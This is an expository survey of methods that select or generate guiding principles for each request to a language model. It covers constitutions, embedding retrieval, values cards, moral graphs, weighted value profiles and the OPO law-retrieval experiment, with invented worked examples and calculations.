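# Choosing Principles for Each Request: Retrieval and Generation of Guidance for Language Model Answers

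## What it means to fit principles to a request

A large language model produces an answer by continuing the text it receives, so one way to steer the answer is to put guidance into that text. This guidance often consists of *principles*, which are sentences or short texts that set out what an answer should attend to, do or avoid, such as "respect privacy" or "avoid harm". A *constitution* is a written list of principles meant to govern a model's behaviour in general. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the word this sense in *Constitutional AI*. They chose it partly because anyone who builds a general AI system has to settle on some principles, even if those stay hidden or implicit.

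Organizations that deploy a model usually write their principles into a *fixed system prompt*, a set of instructions placed unchanged before every conversation. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* that a tutor for young children and a medical assistant need different norms. For many commercial models, the system prompt may be the only place where a deployer can state such norms. This prompt is fitted to the product but not to the individual request, so the medical assistant works under the same instructions whether someone asks about opening hours or describes chest pain.

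Some systems choose principles separately for each request. They may select them from a *principle library*, which is any stored collection of principles, such as a corpus of rules, a constitution, or a moral graph (short descriptions of what people attend to, linked by judgments about which is wiser in a given context). They may also write new ones, as *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) does. A *situated principle* is one selected or written for a particular request.

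### An invented example

Suppose a person writes: "My father has dementia. He keeps asking where my mother is, and she died four years ago. What should I tell him?" This request and the library of six principles below are invented.

| Principle | Text | Bearing on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Do not state falsehoods or encourage others to state them. | Direct: the person is deciding whether to tell the truth. |
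| Comfort in distress | When someone is grieving or frightened, attend to the feeling first. | Direct, for the father and for the person asking. |
| Medical caution | Do not diagnose; refer to professionals where care is needed. | Slight: the request names an illness but asks for no diagnosis. |
| Autonomy | Respect people's right to decide about their own lives. | Arguable: it could concern the father or his child. |
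| Plain formatting | Write short paragraphs without headings or tables. | The same as for any other request. |
| Privacy | Do not ask for or repeat personal details without need. | Slight. |

Honesty and comfort matter most here, and they conflict. Telling the father each time that his wife is dead is honest, but he may grieve again each time. Saying that she is out shopping would spare him that grief with a lie. A principle written for this one request could give more specific guidance than either value does: "Respond to his longing for her, for instance by talking about her, without inventing where she is and without making him learn of her death again." Nobody would include this in a general constitution, because it would be useless for nearly every other request.

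### The pipeline in one line

Let x be the request, S(x) the principles selected or generated for it, M the *answering model* (the language model that writes the reply) and y the answer. Then:

x → S(x) → y = M(x, S(x)), with an optional last step y′ = R(x, y, S(x))

The last step, R, is critique and revision, in which a model judges the draft y against the same principles S(x) and rewrites it. A fixed system prompt is the case where S(x) is the same for every request.

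Writing the fixed prompt this way makes it easier to see what a comparison tests. Comparing two systems that share M and R and differ only in S shows the effect of choosing principles. If only one of them also has a critique step, the comparison mixes the effects of selection and critique. *Reflect* (2026) adds critique to a fixed prompt without any selection. It drafts an answer under one given constitution, then evaluates, criticises and revises the draft.

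There are several ways to produce S(x). One common method uses an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares the request's embedding with that of each stored principle and returns the closest ones. Engineers took this procedure from *retrieval-augmented generation*, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) introduced. As *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes it, this technique fetches relevant outside knowledge and gives it to the model along with the input. The fetched text usually supplies facts, whereas a principle library supplies norms. Another method, the *applicability check*, tests whether the request meets each principle's condition, regardless of how close their meanings are.

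### From a random draw to a choice among sixteen rules

Constitutional AI selected principles crudely, by drawing them at random. Bai and colleagues gave a model prompts designed to elicit harmful content, let it draft a reply, and then had it criticise and rewrite the draft using one principle. They ran four rounds of this per prompt, each with a principle drawn from the 16 they had written about harmlessness. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticises this as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy and possibly illegal, and finally advises against it. The researchers then trained a model on the revisions.

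In the notation above, this S does not depend on x. That is tolerable in training, where the random choices average out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023), which describes a list of principles that the company replaced in January 2026, explains that the model does not consult every principle every time but meets each one many times during training. A single answer gets no such averaging. With the six principles of the dementia example, a critic that picked one at random would have a one in six chance of checking the draft for comfort, and the same chance of checking it for formatting.

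Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. This is weak evidence against larger libraries because, by their own account, many of the 16 principles were quite similar and dealt with harm in a general way, so it would make little difference which one was drawn.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a model choose which principles to apply to each request. They put 16 rules into the prompt, with labels such as "ethical", "candor" and "dated knowledge", and added five worked demonstrations. Each demonstration had a passage of "internal thoughts" before the answer, listing the rules that applied. For the question of who is president of the United States in 2025, the passage includes the fact that the model's knowledge ends in 2021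 and lists the rules on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. The answer then states this limit and gives the information the model has. The model followed the same pattern on new requests, so one model selected the rules and wrote the answer in a single pass.

This choice, too, was used to produce training data. Sun and colleagues removed the rules and the internal thoughts from the resulting texts and trained the original model, LLaMA-65b, on what remained, so the finished assistant answered without seeing any rules. Systems that fit principles to requests at answering time still use S(x), which takes extra computation for every answer but leaves a record of which principles the model received.

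### General principles leave their application open

The main argument for situated principles is that a general principle does not determine what to do in a given case. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the rule "minimize harm". A model may interpret harm narrowly, as physical injury, or broadly, to include emotional and reputational damage, and may switch between the two unpredictably. They also note that Constitutional AI never explicitly checks whether a rule applies to the situation.

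In their most vivid example, they put GPT-4, a 2023 model, in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A passenger had told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in to keep them safe. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, on the grounds that confinement now risked more harm than good.

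Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical theory of interpretation, to argue that a principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open which features of a case matter and how much weight the principle has against others. A longer list of principles does not settle these questions, because someone still has to decide which principle takes precedence, or what to do when none seems to apply.

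*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often principles disagree about which of two answers is better. It used 21 principles from an exercise in which members of the public helped draft a constitution, and two datasets of paired answers that people had compared for safety or harmlessness. For each pair, GPT-4o judged under each principle separately which answer adhered to it better, or whether neither did. A pair counted as consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, as conflict if principles favoured different answers, and as indifference if no principle favoured either. Conflict occurred in 15–20% of pairs. This figure understates how often the list fails to settle the choice, because indifference also leaves the choice to whoever is judging. It also depends on one model's reading of each principle.

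The same paper identifies a difficulty with trying to fix this by writing better rules. More specific principles should conflict less, but they will also apply to fewer requests. This is a trade-off for a fixed list, but a library with a good selection step can avoid part of it, since it can hold many narrow principles, none of which has to apply to most requests.

Some evidence supports more general principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that it could partly replace a long list, although specific principles kept some value. Anthropic also reported in 2023 that much longer and more specific principles tended to generalise worse. Both findings concern training, where a principle has to shape behaviour across all requests, so they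 apply only partly to a situated principle, which has to work for just one. More recent work leans towards specificity. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as goals that may be too general to guide a model without interpretation.

Selection is one remedy for vagueness, and clarifying the rules themselves is another. A study by He and colleagues rewrote ambiguous rules and, separately, added instructions on how to interpret them. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, both measures made a panel of interpreters agree more often on whether an answer complied. The same rewritten rules can then serve every request. Selection still requires interpretation. In the dementia case, someone or something must judge that comfort bears on the request and that medical caution hardly does. But selection records part of that judgment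 in S(x), where people can read it.

### Long lists are hard to follow

The other argument is about size. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that their method was limited because all the rules had to fit into the model's context, the text it can process at once. Space is less of a concern now than in 2023, but a model may not follow every rule that fits.

In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules at once. A program could check every rule, such as using an exact first word, avoiding exclamation marks, and including or avoiding certain words. Kutomanov (2026), who reviews this line of research in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that by 80 rules, almost no essays from any of the five models followed every rule, whatever the rules' format or position. He also cites a 2025 test of 20 models in which the best model included 68% of the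 required words when given the maximum of 500.

These figures need careful reading because flawless answers become rare through arithmetic alone. A model that obeys each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time will obey all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. Every rule in these tests also applied to every answer, whereas most principles in a library of values are irrelevant to a given request, and the task is to find the few that are relevant. A 2024 test in Kutomanov's review comes closer to that situation. Requirements accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns, and repeating them all at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22.3 percentage points on average. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding the instructions, which a selection step could do for the answering model. Six short principles, like those in the example, are too few for size to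 be a reason to select among them.

### Measuring what selection achieves

Most studies in this field score answers with an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates an answer or picks the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the idea, finding that strong models of that time agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Some judges compare answers in pairs. Others use an explicit rubric, according to the overview in *FairJudge* (2026). Bell and colleagues give their judge the same principles that the answering model received. This setup measures *conformance*, or how well the answer follows those principles, but cannot show whether they were the right ones.

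To isolate the quality of selection, researchers need two further conditions: answers written with no principles, and answers written with *oracle principles*, the ones known to be right for the test item and supplied by hand. In the dementia example the oracle might be honesty and comfort. The *share of the oracle gap closed* is then

(selected − none) / (oracle − none)

where each term is the average score under that condition. Suppose that answers to a set of such requests score 60 out of 100 without principles, 69 with selected principles and 75 with oracle principles. Selection has closed (69 − 60) / (75 − 60) = 9/15, or 60% of the gap.

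The share is negative if the selected principles lower the score, and it exceeds 1 if they score higher than the oracle, which can happen when the hand-picked principles were not the best available. It becomes unreliable when the oracle adds little. If the oracle score were 62 instead of 75, one point of noise in the selected score would move the share by 0.5. The formula also leaves out the fixed system prompt. If a prompt containing all six principles scored 70 on the same requests, it would outperform the selection step that closed 60% of the gap.

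## What a principle library contains

Each of the six entries in the dementia example was just one sentence. Other libraries store more, and what they store determines what a selector can compare with the request. The table shows four forms of entry, with invented examples for the same request.

| Form | Example entry | What a selector can match on |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rule | "Do not state falsehoods." | The wording of the rule |
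| Principle inferred from preferences | "Select the answer that acknowledges feelings before giving advice." | The wording, and any record of the cases in which the principle mattered |
| Values card tied to a context | "Following his longing", for moments when someone with memory loss asks for a person who has died | The context, and people's judgments about which card is wiser there |
| Weighted profile of values | Compassion 0.5, honesty 0.3, harmony 0.2 | The topic of the request, or the person or group it comes from |

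Constitutional AI used bare rules, with no stated conditions for when they apply, and so does OPO, a system that searches a corpus of legal and moral rules. The weakness of bare rules is that their wording often has little in common with the requests they govern. For example, "Do not state falsehoods" may apply to a request about a father with dementia, but it contains no words about fathers or dementia. Some libraries therefore attach to each rule an explicit condition that a selector can test.

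### Principles inferred from people's choices

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the one that an annotator preferred. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover the principles behind such marks. They look for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

where p_o stands for the annotators' choices, p_M(c) for the choices that a model M makes when it follows c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. Their algorithm has five steps:

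1. A model reads each pair together with the annotator's choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups the proposals by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. It keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant.
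5. The program drops principles that do not help to reconstruct the choices, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs (the default setting). It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top n.

The method can recover preferences that differ from the model's own. Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices in samples from AlpacaEval, a collection of compared answers, and inferred a constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the reversed choices 66% of the time with this constitution and 27% without it. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

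The fifth step suits a constitution meant for all requests, but not a library from which principles are selected for each request. A principle about dementia would be irrelevant to nearly every pair, so the 10% threshold would remove it. The ranking also favours broad principles. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, one principle is relevant to 800 and right in 57% of them, while another is relevant to 120 and right in 90%. The broad one scores 456 − 344 = 112 and the narrow one 108 − 12 = 96, although the narrow one is far more reliable where it applies. Someone building a library for selection could keep the narrow principles and store the relevance records from step 4 with them.

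A choice between two answers also does not reveal the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" An annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model might infer that people like detail, but the annotator had written that the other answer seemed dismissive because of its request to rephrase "in English". The paper's proposed method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore starts from written reasons.

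It distinguishes principles by their origin. *Contextual* principles come from people's reactions to actual answers, here the reasons annotators gave in the HelpSteer2 dataset. *General* principles come from what people expect or fear of AI in advance, here survey answers from the PRISM dataset. Contextual principles arose in particular conversations, but the finished entries include no context that a selector could match, so they are not situated principles.

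For both kinds, a model turns the statements into candidate principles, a program clusters them, and the model summarises the most central candidates of each cluster. The program then scores contextual principles by how well they predict annotators' choices. General principles have no such choices to predict, so the program scores them by how close together the candidates in their cluster are, as a rough sign of consensus. The constitution in the experiment contained five principles of each kind.

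The researchers compared the grounded list with a constitution from the inverse method. Of 51 survey participants who saw both lists, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, and the only significant difference between the lists was on fairness, where principles from the inverse method scored higher. The first group seems to have preferred the grounded list for its overall coverage. A selector shows the answering model only a few entries, so ratings of single principles are at least as relevant to its use as preferences between whole lists.

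The team also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, 11% of the grounded version's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other version's. This supports including general principles in training, but the experiment did not test selecting principles for each request.

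### Values cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed a library whose entries do include contexts. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

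A *values card* records such criteria under a title and a one-line summary. Because the criteria are things to attend to, a card is more specific than a word like "honesty". The paper splits honesty into several cards. "Epistemic Humility" includes attention to doubts about one's own claim, while "Embodied Authenticity" includes attention to bodily sensations that show whether one fully endorses what one is saying. The two cards would give a model different guidance.

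GPT-4 interviewed people to produce the cards. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, or one asking for a description of the January 6 rioters' weapons. The participant then explained what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the answer was a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. GPT-4 then drafted a card, which the participant could correct. A separate step merged cards that expressed the same value.

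In the published case study, 97% of participants arrived at a card, but a card can leave out conditions that the participant placed on it. In one interview, a participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for conversations with fellow Christians, because she thought it wrong to encourage other faiths. The interviewer ended the conversation there, and the card doesn't include this restriction.

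### The moral graph

Cards alone don't establish which one should prevail, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked for comparisons. They stored each result as a tuple (context, card 1, card 2), which means that card 2 is wiser than card 1 in that context. A context is a short phrase, such as "when advising someone in distress", that a language model writes from the user's question. Card 2 counts as wiser if people who learn to choose by it no longer need card 1 in that context, because card 2 clarifies what mattered about card 1 or balances it with other concerns. A good graph would therefore contain some answers to conflicts such as the one between honesty and comfort.

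To collect these judgments, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added an edge, or link, between the two values to the graph. The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. The process yielded 85 cards and 100 edges. At three stories each, participants made about 1,500 judgments, or an average of at most 15 per edge.

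PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for web pages, ranks the cards within a context. A page scores highly when high-scoring pages link to it. In the graph, each edge from a less wise card to a wiser one works like a link, so a card gains more from being judged wiser than a high-scoring card. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy" was the most frequent card among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more edges, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method ranks expert views highly, though the evidence is limited to one card in one scenario.

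### Four cards for the dementia request

Suppose a moral graph contains the following invented cards and edges for the context "when someone with memory loss asks for a person who has died".

| Card | What to attend to | Judged wiser than | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the record | Facts he has lost; moments when he can take them in | – | 0.13 |
| Changing the subject | Activities that take his mind off the question | – | 0.13 |
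| Keeping him calm | Signs of distress; words that settle him | Correcting the record; Changing the subject | 0.34 |
| Following his longing | The feeling behind the question; memories of her that he likes to share | Keeping him calm | 0.41 |

A model first reads the request and names its context, perhaps "when a parent with dementia asks for a dead spouse". A program compares this phrase with the contexts in the graph, finds the one above, and ranks the cards on that context's edges. "Keeping him calm" has beaten two cards and "Following his longing" only one, so a simple count would put "Keeping him calm" first. PageRank, with the usual damping factor of 0.85, puts "Following his longing" first because the card it beat had a high score. The answering model receives "Following his longing" and might suggest that the child ask the father how he and his wife met.

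Most of the risk is that the model will name the wrong context. Ranking can't correct that mistake. If the model had written "when someone asks whether to lie", the program would have searched a different set of edges, where a card about truthfulness might rank highest.

### What became of the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues proposed two ways to use the graph for training. In the first, they would generate answers to the users' questions, identify the moral context, and retrieve the highest-ranking card for it. Annotators or a language model would rate how well each answer follows that card, and the model being trained would learn from the ratings. They would repeat the retrieval at every turn of a conversation, since a person who starts with a practical question may later become distressed. In the second, they would generate answers under every card that applies, rank these answers by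 the cards' positions in the graph, and train a reward model on the ranking. They tested neither and wrote that more work was needed to evaluate whether either was viable.

The paper demonstrates retrieval at answering time once. An author chatted with GPT-4 about a child who did not want to take his prescribed Ritalin. At each turn, the system generated context phrases from the conversation, matched them with those in the graph, and reasoned about the retrieved card before answering. This shows that the procedure can run, but one conversation held by a designer of the system cannot show whether it improves answers.

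A follow-up project was meant to produce such a measure. In his grant proposal, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers. He also mentioned earlier experiments with retrieval but gave no results. In his final report on the grant, he said only that other sources had funded the project and directed readers to a newsletter. Around the same time, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page listed a large synthetic moral graph for training an open model as work in progress.

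The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, appears to be the product of this work. The developers used a chain of prompts to identify what deserves attention in each of a set of synthetic questions, then trained the model on the resulting answers. The model marks passages of its replies with the consideration behind them. Its documentation reports no evaluation, states that no paper accompanies the model, and does not mention the moral graph. The institute's *Wise AI* page describes an earlier GPT-4 prototype that also worked out moral considerations for itself. The page calls the result "significantly wiser" but offers no data.

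We found no published test of retrieval from a moral graph at answering time, though an obscure one may exist. Seo, Yuan and Bu's ValuesRAG retrieves information about cultural values, but not from a moral graph.

### Profiles of weighted values

A profile gives the model several weighted values at once. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built profiles from 1,618 dilemmas posted to a Reddit forum where strangers judge the posters' conduct. Each dilemma came with many judgments of whether the conduct was acceptable and the reasons for them. They extracted 3,783 expressions of value from human and model reasons, clustered them, and had five annotators refine the clusters into a list of 60 values.

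The method works in three steps:

1. Count how often people invoke each of the 60 values across the whole dataset.
2. For each topic, draw a distribution over the values that may deviate moderately from these overall frequencies.
3. For each judgment that the model has to make, sample a profile from the topic's distribution, for instance its three most prominent values with weights that add up to 1, and put it into the prompt.

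The model then judges the dilemma many times, once for each human judgment. Russo and colleagues measured the gap between the share of people who found the conduct acceptable and the share of model responses that did. The best approach without profiles, a panel of ten models mostly from 2024, had an average gap of 22 percentage points. Profiles reduced the average gap to 8 points overall, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most. Profiles built in the same way from the six broad categories of psychology's moral foundations theory brought no improvement. This suggests that a library needs fairly specific entries, at least for reproducing the spread of opinion.

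Two features of the study limit what it shows about selection. The overall frequencies came from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas used to test the method. The score measures how well many samples together match a crowd, whereas a person who asks for advice usually gets one answer, shaped by one randomly drawn profile. The selector also receives only the topic, so if the topic were "family", the dementia request would draw on the same distribution as a dispute over paying for a brother's studies.

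A weight of 0.3 for honesty may also mean different things to the model that assigns it and the model that follows it. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts expressed given values, on a scale from −10 to 10. In 48% of cases, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value. Deriving scores from comparisons between texts lowered the disagreement rate to 29%.

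### When no entry fits

The actual moral graph was built from three questions, none of them about dementia. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an early report on the case study, gives "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make" as typical contexts. Contexts this broad let a small library appear to cover everything. Either would match the dementia request, and a selector would return a card that people wrote with abortion, homework or rioters in mind. Such a card might sensibly advise helping the person think the decision through, but it would contain nothing about the father.

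Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether cards transfer between scenarios. They showed participants cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the others. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise. The result may also mean that the cards are too general for the scenario to matter, in which case a selector would gain little. A program had also picked which cards to show based on their similarity to the participant's own value, which would favour transfer.

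When a selector finds no good match, it can return the closest entry, fall back on a general principle, leave the answering model without guidance, or have a model write a new principle. Returning the closest entry is the riskiest option because the answering model cannot distinguish a poor match from a good one unless it also receives a score or is free to ignore the entry.

Some gaps in a library come from how people built it. In HelpSteer2, annotators' reasons included words related to safety in 2.5% of records and words related to fairness in 0.7%, compared with 10.7% and 11.5% in the PRISM survey. *Beyond Preferences* explains that people rarely comment on what a model already does well, or on dangers that seldom arise in ordinary use. A library built only from reactions to answers will therefore have few principles for rare but serious cases. The moral graph has gaps where people disagree,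 because its builders left out an edge when participants could not agree on its direction. This happened about 4% of the time, and the model must then use its own discretion.

The researchers and GPT-4 also shaped what the library holds. The researchers chose the three questions. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, named the contexts and wrote the stories, using prompts designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway the vote. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought that their card had ended up in a fair position. But they had not used a model that followed the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked. *Beyond Preferences* treats the principles from its own method only as candidates, which the people affected should still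 discuss and ratify.

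## Finding stored principles by similarity of meaning

Searching the library by embeddings, or *similarity retrieval*, requires no training, and maintainers can add or delete a principle at any time without changing the answering model. However, closeness of meaning is only a rough guide to whether a principle matters for a request.

### How the search works

The procedure has five steps:

1. A program computes an embedding for every principle in the library and stores the resulting vectors (lists of numbers).
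2. When a request arrives, the program computes its embedding with the same model.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between the request and each principle.
4. It sorts the principles by this score and keeps the top k, where k is a number the developers choose.
5. It inserts the text of those k principles into the prompt, next to the request.

For a request vector q and a principle vector p, the cosine similarity is

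cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some programs rank by straight-line distance instead. When all vectors have length 1, ‖q − p‖² = 2 − 2 cos(q, p), so both measures produce the same ranking.

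Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no meaning a person could name. For the dementia example, suppose each text has only three numbers, which measure how much it concerns health, grief and rules of conduct. The request mentions an illness and a death but has little to do with rules, so its vector might be (7, 6, 2).

| Principle | Health | Grief | Rules of conduct | Cosine with the request |
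|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical caution | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Comfort in distress | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.59 |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Honesty | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.28 |
| Plain formatting | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.21 |

For medical caution, the calculation is (7×9 + 6×2 + 2×1) / (√89 × √86) = 77 / 87.5 = 0.88. For honesty, it is (7×0 + 6×1 + 2×9) / (√89 × √82) = 24 / 85.4 = 0.28.

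With k = 2, the answering model receives the principles on medical caution and comfort. It might console the child and recommend talking with the father's doctor without addressing whether to tell the father the truth. The medical caution principle ranks first because it shares the request's topic, although the honesty principle is more relevant to the decision. Raising k is a poor remedy here because the program doesn't retrieve the honesty principle until k = 5, when it retrieves every principle except the formatting rule.

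Actual embedding models have a related weakness. *ELITE* (2025) tested several common models on questions about novels. For each question, a language model wrote one clue that helped answer it and one useless clue that copied the question's sentence structure. All but one of the embedding models tended to place the useless clue closer to the question. The exception was trained specifically for retrieval and embeds questions differently from answers, but it still failed on some types of question.

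Expanding the request before embedding it can improve the match. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes this technique for finding survey questions related to a target question. A model first writes a short reflection on the target, and a program embeds the two texts together. In the dementia case, the reflection might be "The person is deciding whether to tell a painful truth", which would bring the embedded text much closer to the honesty principle. But the model would then have done most of the selecting by writing the reflection.

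The same study also uses BM25, an older method that scores texts by the words they share, which would give honesty a score of zero here.

### An early test with nearly a million rules

The largest early test of similarity retrieval for norms is *Align on the Fly* (2023), which introduced On-the-fly Preference Optimization (OPO), a method that involves no training. OPO's library contains 957,778 rules, of which 953,747 are Chinese laws and regulations. The rest are 655 moral rules from middle-school textbooks, 2,376 rules from the guidelines of companies and associations, and 1,000 explanations of social norms. For the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-4 labelled examples from NormBank, a collection of everyday situations, and had it explain why the behaviour in each was expected, okay or unexpected.

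OPO embeds each question, finds the most similar rules and adds them to the prompt until it reaches a length limit, which was 1,000 in the main experiment. The researchers tested 15 models, all from 2023 or earlier, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. People wrote or labelled three of the sets, and GPT-4 generated the other two from rules in the library. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

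| Test set | Questions | GPT-4 without rules | GPT-4 with retrieved rules | Average gain over 15 models | Models that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, from exams | 1,706 | 57.2 | 62.3 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Law, generated | 411 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| School morality | 741 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Social norms | 2,000 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Professional morality, generated | 264 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 3.2 | 0 |

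Retrieval helped most with law, where a rule often contains the answer. For example, Article 22 of China's Criminal Law allows a lighter punishment for someone who has only prepared a crime. A model given this article can use it to answer an exam question, as it would use an encyclopedia entry. The rule serves as a fact here, so the result is closer to ordinary retrieval-augmented generation than to guidance on how to treat someone.

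The morality sets are more closely related to values, but the gains on them are less convincing. On school morality, six of the 15 models did worse with retrieved rules. A typical textbook rule is to care for others with goodwill, which probably does little to help a model choose among four plausible options.

On social norms, two weak models that started at 35.5% and 38.5% each gained more than 11 points, while GPT-4 gained less than half a point. The library and the questions for this test both came from NormBank, so the weaker models may have learned how its annotators apply their labels as well as which norms matter.

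### How much of the oracle gap retrieval closed

The researchers knew which rules each question in the two generated sets came from, so they could run an oracle condition using those rules instead of the retrieved ones. The human-written sets have no record of source rules. The following table lists the share of the oracle gap closed, calculated with the formula, for five models on the generated law questions.

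| Model | No rules | Retrieved rules | Oracle rules | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 76% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 67.6 | 81.0 | 88.6 | 64% |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 81.8 | 87.4 | 91.5 | 58% |
| XuanYuan-70B | 84.7 | 94.2 | 95.4 | 89% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 79.1 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 104% |

For GPT-4, the retrieved rules produced (94.65 − 84.43) / (97.81 − 84.43) = 10.22 / 13.38, or 76%, of the improvement possible with the oracle rules. The retrieved rules added 42 correct answers, and the oracle rules would have added 55. The median share across all 15 models is also 76%.

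ChatGLM2-6B's share exceeded 100% because it answered one more question correctly with retrieved rules than with oracle rules, a difference that may be due to chance. On the professional morality set, GPT-4's gap was eight questions, too few for the share to be meaningful.

Oracle rules are also not always a ceiling, because a model may handle any added text badly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that, in models of up to 3 billion parameters, retrieved passages led to wrong answers on many factual questions that the models answered correctly without them. Oracle passages did about as much damage as noisy ones. One 3-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% of a pilot set correctly without retrieval and about 12% with it, even when the prompt allowed it to ignore the passages. If oracle principles lower the score too, the formula's denominator becomes negative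 and the share is meaningless.

### Why these figures flatter retrieval

The generated questions were well suited to similarity search. To create each one, the researchers picked a rule at random, added the rules most similar to it, and had GPT-4 write a question from them. A second GPT-4 call then checked the question against the same rules, and human annotators removed unreasonable questions. The library was therefore certain to contain the right rule, and the question probably shared some of its vocabulary. Real users don't base their questions on the library's rules, so it may have nothing suitable for someone who asks, for example, what to tell a father with dementia.

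GPT-4 gained 5.0 points on the exam questions, about half of its 10.2-point gain on the generated ones. Part of this difference may come from the exam questions, which the researchers suspect are more complex. The exam set had no oracle condition, so it is unclear how often retrieval missed the right law and how often the model received it but still answered wrongly.

OPO also restricted each search to the matching part of the library. For a school morality question, it searched only the 655 textbook rules. For a law question, it first looked for the name of a province or region and then searched only national laws and the laws of that place. Similarity alone can't reliably replace this filter, because two provinces may have almost identical noise regulations when only one province's regulations apply to a given resident. Requests to a chatbot aren't labeled with the right part of the library,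 so a general system would need an extra step to choose it, and that step would sometimes choose wrongly.

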